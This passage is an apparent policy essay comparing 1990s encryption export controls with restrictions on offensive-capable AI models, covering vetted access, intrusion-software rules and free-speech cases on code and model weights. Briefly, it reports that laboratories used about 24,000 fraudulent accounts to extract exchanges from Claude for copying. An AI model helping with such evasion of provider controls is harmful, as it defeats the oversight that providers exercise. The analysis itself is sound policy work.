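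Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative also push people towards tools that nobody monitors. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said their organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is good evidence that staff ignore bans on convenient tools, but weak evidence about security work. Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 is a better example of the effect Gomes describes. It resembles the German banks' decision to buy strong encryption from Brokat when American browsers couldn't provide it.

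Gomes accepts that supervised alternatives would keep more users where someone can monitor them. Gomes's argument therefore counts against refusing defenders outright, but much less against a vetting scheme that admits them quickly.

### Weaker public versions and approved users

Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, is comparable to Netscape's weaker export browser. The special certificates of 1997 are an even closer match to current practice. They switched on strong encryption that an export browser already contained, much as OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol for an approved user.

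Weakened encryption and restricted AI models do different kinds of harm. A 40-bit key left a customer's messages open to anyone with enough computing power. The customer might have believed they were safe, since few people who bought software in 1996 knew how long its keys were. A model's refusal doesn't make anyone's system weaker, although flaws the model would have found remain. The user also learns of the refusal at once and can try another model.

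Supporters of vetted access can point out that the banking exception worked. Banks had strong encryption years before the January 2000 rule, and once a bank had a certificate, its customers got strong encryption without applying for anything. Firefox users benefited in the same way when Mozilla fixed the flaws Mythos Preview found. But small websites couldn't get the certificates, just as lone researchers can't get the most permissive AI tiers today.

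An encryption exporter could wait more than a year for a decision based on unwritten criteria, while Anthropic publishes its criteria for exceptions and usually aims to decide within two weeks. These exceptions would matter less once defenders could download a comparable model, but organisations without the hardware to run one would still need them.

### Restrictions that outlast their purpose

Export-grade options stayed on web servers for 15 years after companies stopped needing them, because millions of administrators each had to switch them off. The comparison fits hosted models poorly, because Anthropic can change a filter on its own servers in a day and every customer gets the new version at once.

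A restriction can still stay in place after the reason for it is gone. The government kept the 56-bit limit for most users until 2000, though EFF's machine had broken a 56-bit key in 1998. After the June order, Anthropic added a filter to block the Amazon researchers' technique. It kept the filter when the controls ended, although weaker models could already produce the same results. Moussouris complained in July that American defenders were playing with "our goalie's hands" tied.

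Under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, the control on a closed model would have lapsed once open models caught up. The encryption controls lacked this sensible provision.

### What a model can do that encryption cannot

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a criminal's messages, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but it doesn't get anyone into a computer. A capable AI model can find a software flaw and write the exploit for it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed several similarities between AI and cryptography: both are immaterial, run on general-purpose hardware, have a wide range of legitimate uses, and can be used "to protect as well as harm". The report predicted that governments would try similar controls on AI, and cited the encryption rules as an example of poor regulation to avoid. That comparison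 was more convincing in 2018, when AI models could not yet carry out most of an attack on a company's network.

The two kinds of harm also depend differently on how many people have the technology. In the 1990s, officials feared losing the ability to read messages. How much they lost depended on how many people used encryption, so a few copies of PGP abroad mattered little, and a control that leaked could still be mostly effective. However, one skilled group with one copy of a strong AI model could break into many companies. This greater danger strengthens the case for restriction, but it also helps critics, because the restriction has to be much tighter to work.

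Access to ordinary hosted models is controlled much less tightly than that. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The laboratories wanted to copy the model, not to attack anyone with it, and vetting schemes check users much more carefully than ordinary hosted services do. Still, Stout concludes that the companies providing access are best placed to prevent misuse, because they can see payments, account creation and patterns of use before any regulator can.

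### Costly training and easy copying

A graduate student could write an encryption program short enough to print in a textbook. Training a large AI model is much harder, although anyone with enough storage can download a finished one such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They also report that the 50 top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States or China.

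A government that wants to control AI therefore has only a few companies to supervise, while anyone with the right mathematics could have written an encryption program. But it becomes cheaper to match a given model over time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over three years, that reduces it by a factor of

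$$2^{36/8} \approx 23.$$

The computing to train a model that once cost $50 million would then cost about $2 million, before counting any improvement in chips. Once one developer publishes the weights, nobody else has to pay to train that model.

Stout argues that export controls work best on physical equipment, such as the special refrigerators that many quantum computers need, because officials can trace it. Even these controls may only delay access to the technology. Stout cites a study of a 2007 US rule on exports to China, which found that the rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term but also led the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents in the same technologies. If the study is right, export controls help create competitors that eventually make the controls ineffective.

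### The power to withdraw a model

Published model weights are like PGP after it spread abroad, in that nobody can recall them. But a provider can repair or withdraw a hosted model within hours. Corgea, a software security company that supports the comparison, concedes that a hosted model has "a real chokepoint", which makes restrictions easier to enforce.

Woodward and Rogoyski offer satellite navigation as a better precedent for this kind of control. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Even close allies did this, because no American promise could fully reassure them. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models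 that might be switched off overnight.

Governments can leave a foreign supplier more cheaply now than they could under the encryption controls. Woodward and Rogoyski think that almost no other country can afford to train leading models, but that many could run open-weight ones for sensitive government work at a cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Each sudden withdrawal of a model gives those countries another reason to switch, so the power to withdraw models is useful in an emergency but becomes less useful the more often a government uses it.

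The differences affect the argument as follows. "Restriction" here includes vetted access.

| Difference from encryption | Which side it helps | Once a comparable open-weight model exists |
|---|---|---|
| A model can attack as well as protect | Restriction | It is still a reason to hold back stronger models, but a weak reason to keep the matched one from defenders |
| One copy can do serious harm | Both, because the danger is greater but leaks matter more | Attackers have their copy, so restricting the hosted model prevents little |
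| Training is expensive | Restriction | The cost no longer protects that model, though it still limits who can build the next one |
| A provider can repair or withdraw a hosted model | Restriction, unless governments withdraw models often | Withdrawal takes the model from its users and leaves attackers with the open one |

### A closer precedent in the rules on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to control hacking tools directly. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, added rules on "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to extract data or run an outsider's commands. The main targets were companies selling surveillance tools to governments. These rules are a closer precedent for AI restrictions than encryption controls are, because officials feared break-ins and defenders needed much of the same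 knowledge as attackers.

The members tried to limit the damage by leaving the malicious programs themselves uncontrolled. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or direct such programs, and the technical information needed to develop them.

The controls on information caused much of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by writing a small exploit, and an explanation of how the exploit works can also show how to develop intrusion software. Under US rules, sending that explanation to a software company abroad would be an export, and giving it to a foreign colleague in the next office would be a deemed export. Incident responders would have the same problem when showing foreign colleagues how an attack worked.

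In 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to put the agreement into effect, and researchers objected strongly. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the department that the draft was "overbroad, vague, and will damage US cyber-defense companies and researchers". The department had published questions and answers to clarify the wording, but Bratus thought they made the draft neither narrower nor clearer. Licensing could also be too slow, because a company under attack needs help within hours and a licence can take weeks. Moussouris writes that the original wording threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders".

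The United States did not adopt the draft and instead asked the other members to change the agreement. Techzine reports that Moussouris worked on this from 2013 to 2017 as part of a technical expert group. In December 2017 the members exempted the exchange of technical information for reporting flaws to those who can fix them and for responding to incidents.

The US rule followed in October 2021. Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) justifies it by saying that the tools could be used for surveillance, espionage or network disruption. The rule requires a licence for the controlled items, but an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) lets companies send them to most countries without one. Mayer Brown (2021) notes that the exception limits both destination and use. Exporters can't rely on it, for example, if they have reason to know that someone will use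 the tool on a system without the owner's permission. KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022) reports that the department revised the exception in May 2022 after public comments.

DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) says the exception depends so heavily on the facts of each export that it is useful only for a narrow range of exports. A large security company can pay lawyers to work out whether it qualifies, but for a small one that cost may itself be an obstacle, as it was under the encryption rules.

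Critics of AI restrictions can fairly cite this history. Experts from many governments wrote a control on attack tools that also caught defenders, and it took four years to repair the wording and another four to produce a US rule. But the researchers' success also shows that governments can keep a control on attack tools and exempt defensive work. They did not have to choose between the original wording and no control at all. (Whether the rule has kept such tools from abusive governments is a separate question.)

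Lutnick's letter of 12 June contained no exemption for flaw reporting or incident response, but a future order could include one. That would remove the legal obstacle, but a hosted model could still refuse, because its provider has to judge from the text of a request whether the user is reporting a flaw. The exemption would therefore work best alongside vetting of users. Defenders who use a published open-weight model would need it less, because export rules generally do not cover published software.

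### How far the speech cases reach model weights

EFF says the encryption cases helped to establish that "code is speech". The best-known case, Bernstein's, supports that claim less than EFF suggests, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion. The Sixth Circuit's decision in Junger's case still stands, but another appeals court has since criticised its reasoning.

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Defense Distributed, a company that shares computer files for making guns with 3D printers. New Jersey had banned people from distributing such files to residents who were not registered or licensed as firearms manufacturers. The company argued that all computer code is protected expression. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code but does not do so automatically. Whoever claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Judges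 should consider:

- what kind of code it is
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

The Sixth Circuit had compared source code to a musical score, which few people can read but musicians use to communicate. The Third Circuit rejected the comparison because playing music is always expressive, while some code only makes a machine do something. It cited the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who wrote that robbing a bank is the best way to teach someone how to rob one, though nobody has a right to teach it that way. The court did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because Defense Distributed had not explained clearly enough what they contained or how people used them.

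Model weights would probably do badly under this test. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but even an expert can't understand a model by reading its billions of numbers. People mostly share weights so that a computer can run them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue that weights should not receive First Amendment protection.

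Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A ban on weights might violate the rights of people who could not otherwise use a model, though most people use hosted ones. Publishing weights might also be protected if someone did it mainly to protest against AI regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary. A court can treat code as protected speech and still uphold a restriction on it. The Second Circuit, another appeals court, did this in 2001 with a program for unlocking DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

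Researchers may have a stronger claim than Rozenshtein's argument suggests. A laboratory that publishes weights so that other scientists can examine the calculations inside a model and check the laboratory's findings is communicating with those scientists. Under the Third Circuit's test, the purpose and the audience both matter. But an attacker would download the same file, so a court that protected the scientific use would still have to decide whether the danger justified the restriction.

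Others think lawmakers should be cautious. The digital rights group CDT (2024) told the US government that the First Amendment might require it to tailor its policies on open models. An article in Lawfare warns that lawmakers must pay attention to exactly which part of an AI system they regulate, because inputs, outputs, algorithms and weights raise different issues.

The Third Circuit's decision does not settle the question nationally. It binds federal courts in only a few eastern states, and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, in the Ninth Circuit. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more", or only code with further signs of expression.

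For now, publishers of open weights may get more protection from ordinary statutes and regulations than from the Constitution. The export rules exempt published software, and the Berman Amendment stops the president from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials". Stout notes that courts relied on the amendment when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and expects it to be an obstacle to any ban on a free model file under the same powers. According to War on the Rocks, Legion LegalTech also cited it in its lawsuit over Fable 5. Harvard Law Review explains that the export rules come from a different statute that has no such limit, so an argument based on the amendment is weaker against the June order. Congress could also repeal the amendment or rewrite the export exemption, which it could not do to a constitutional right.
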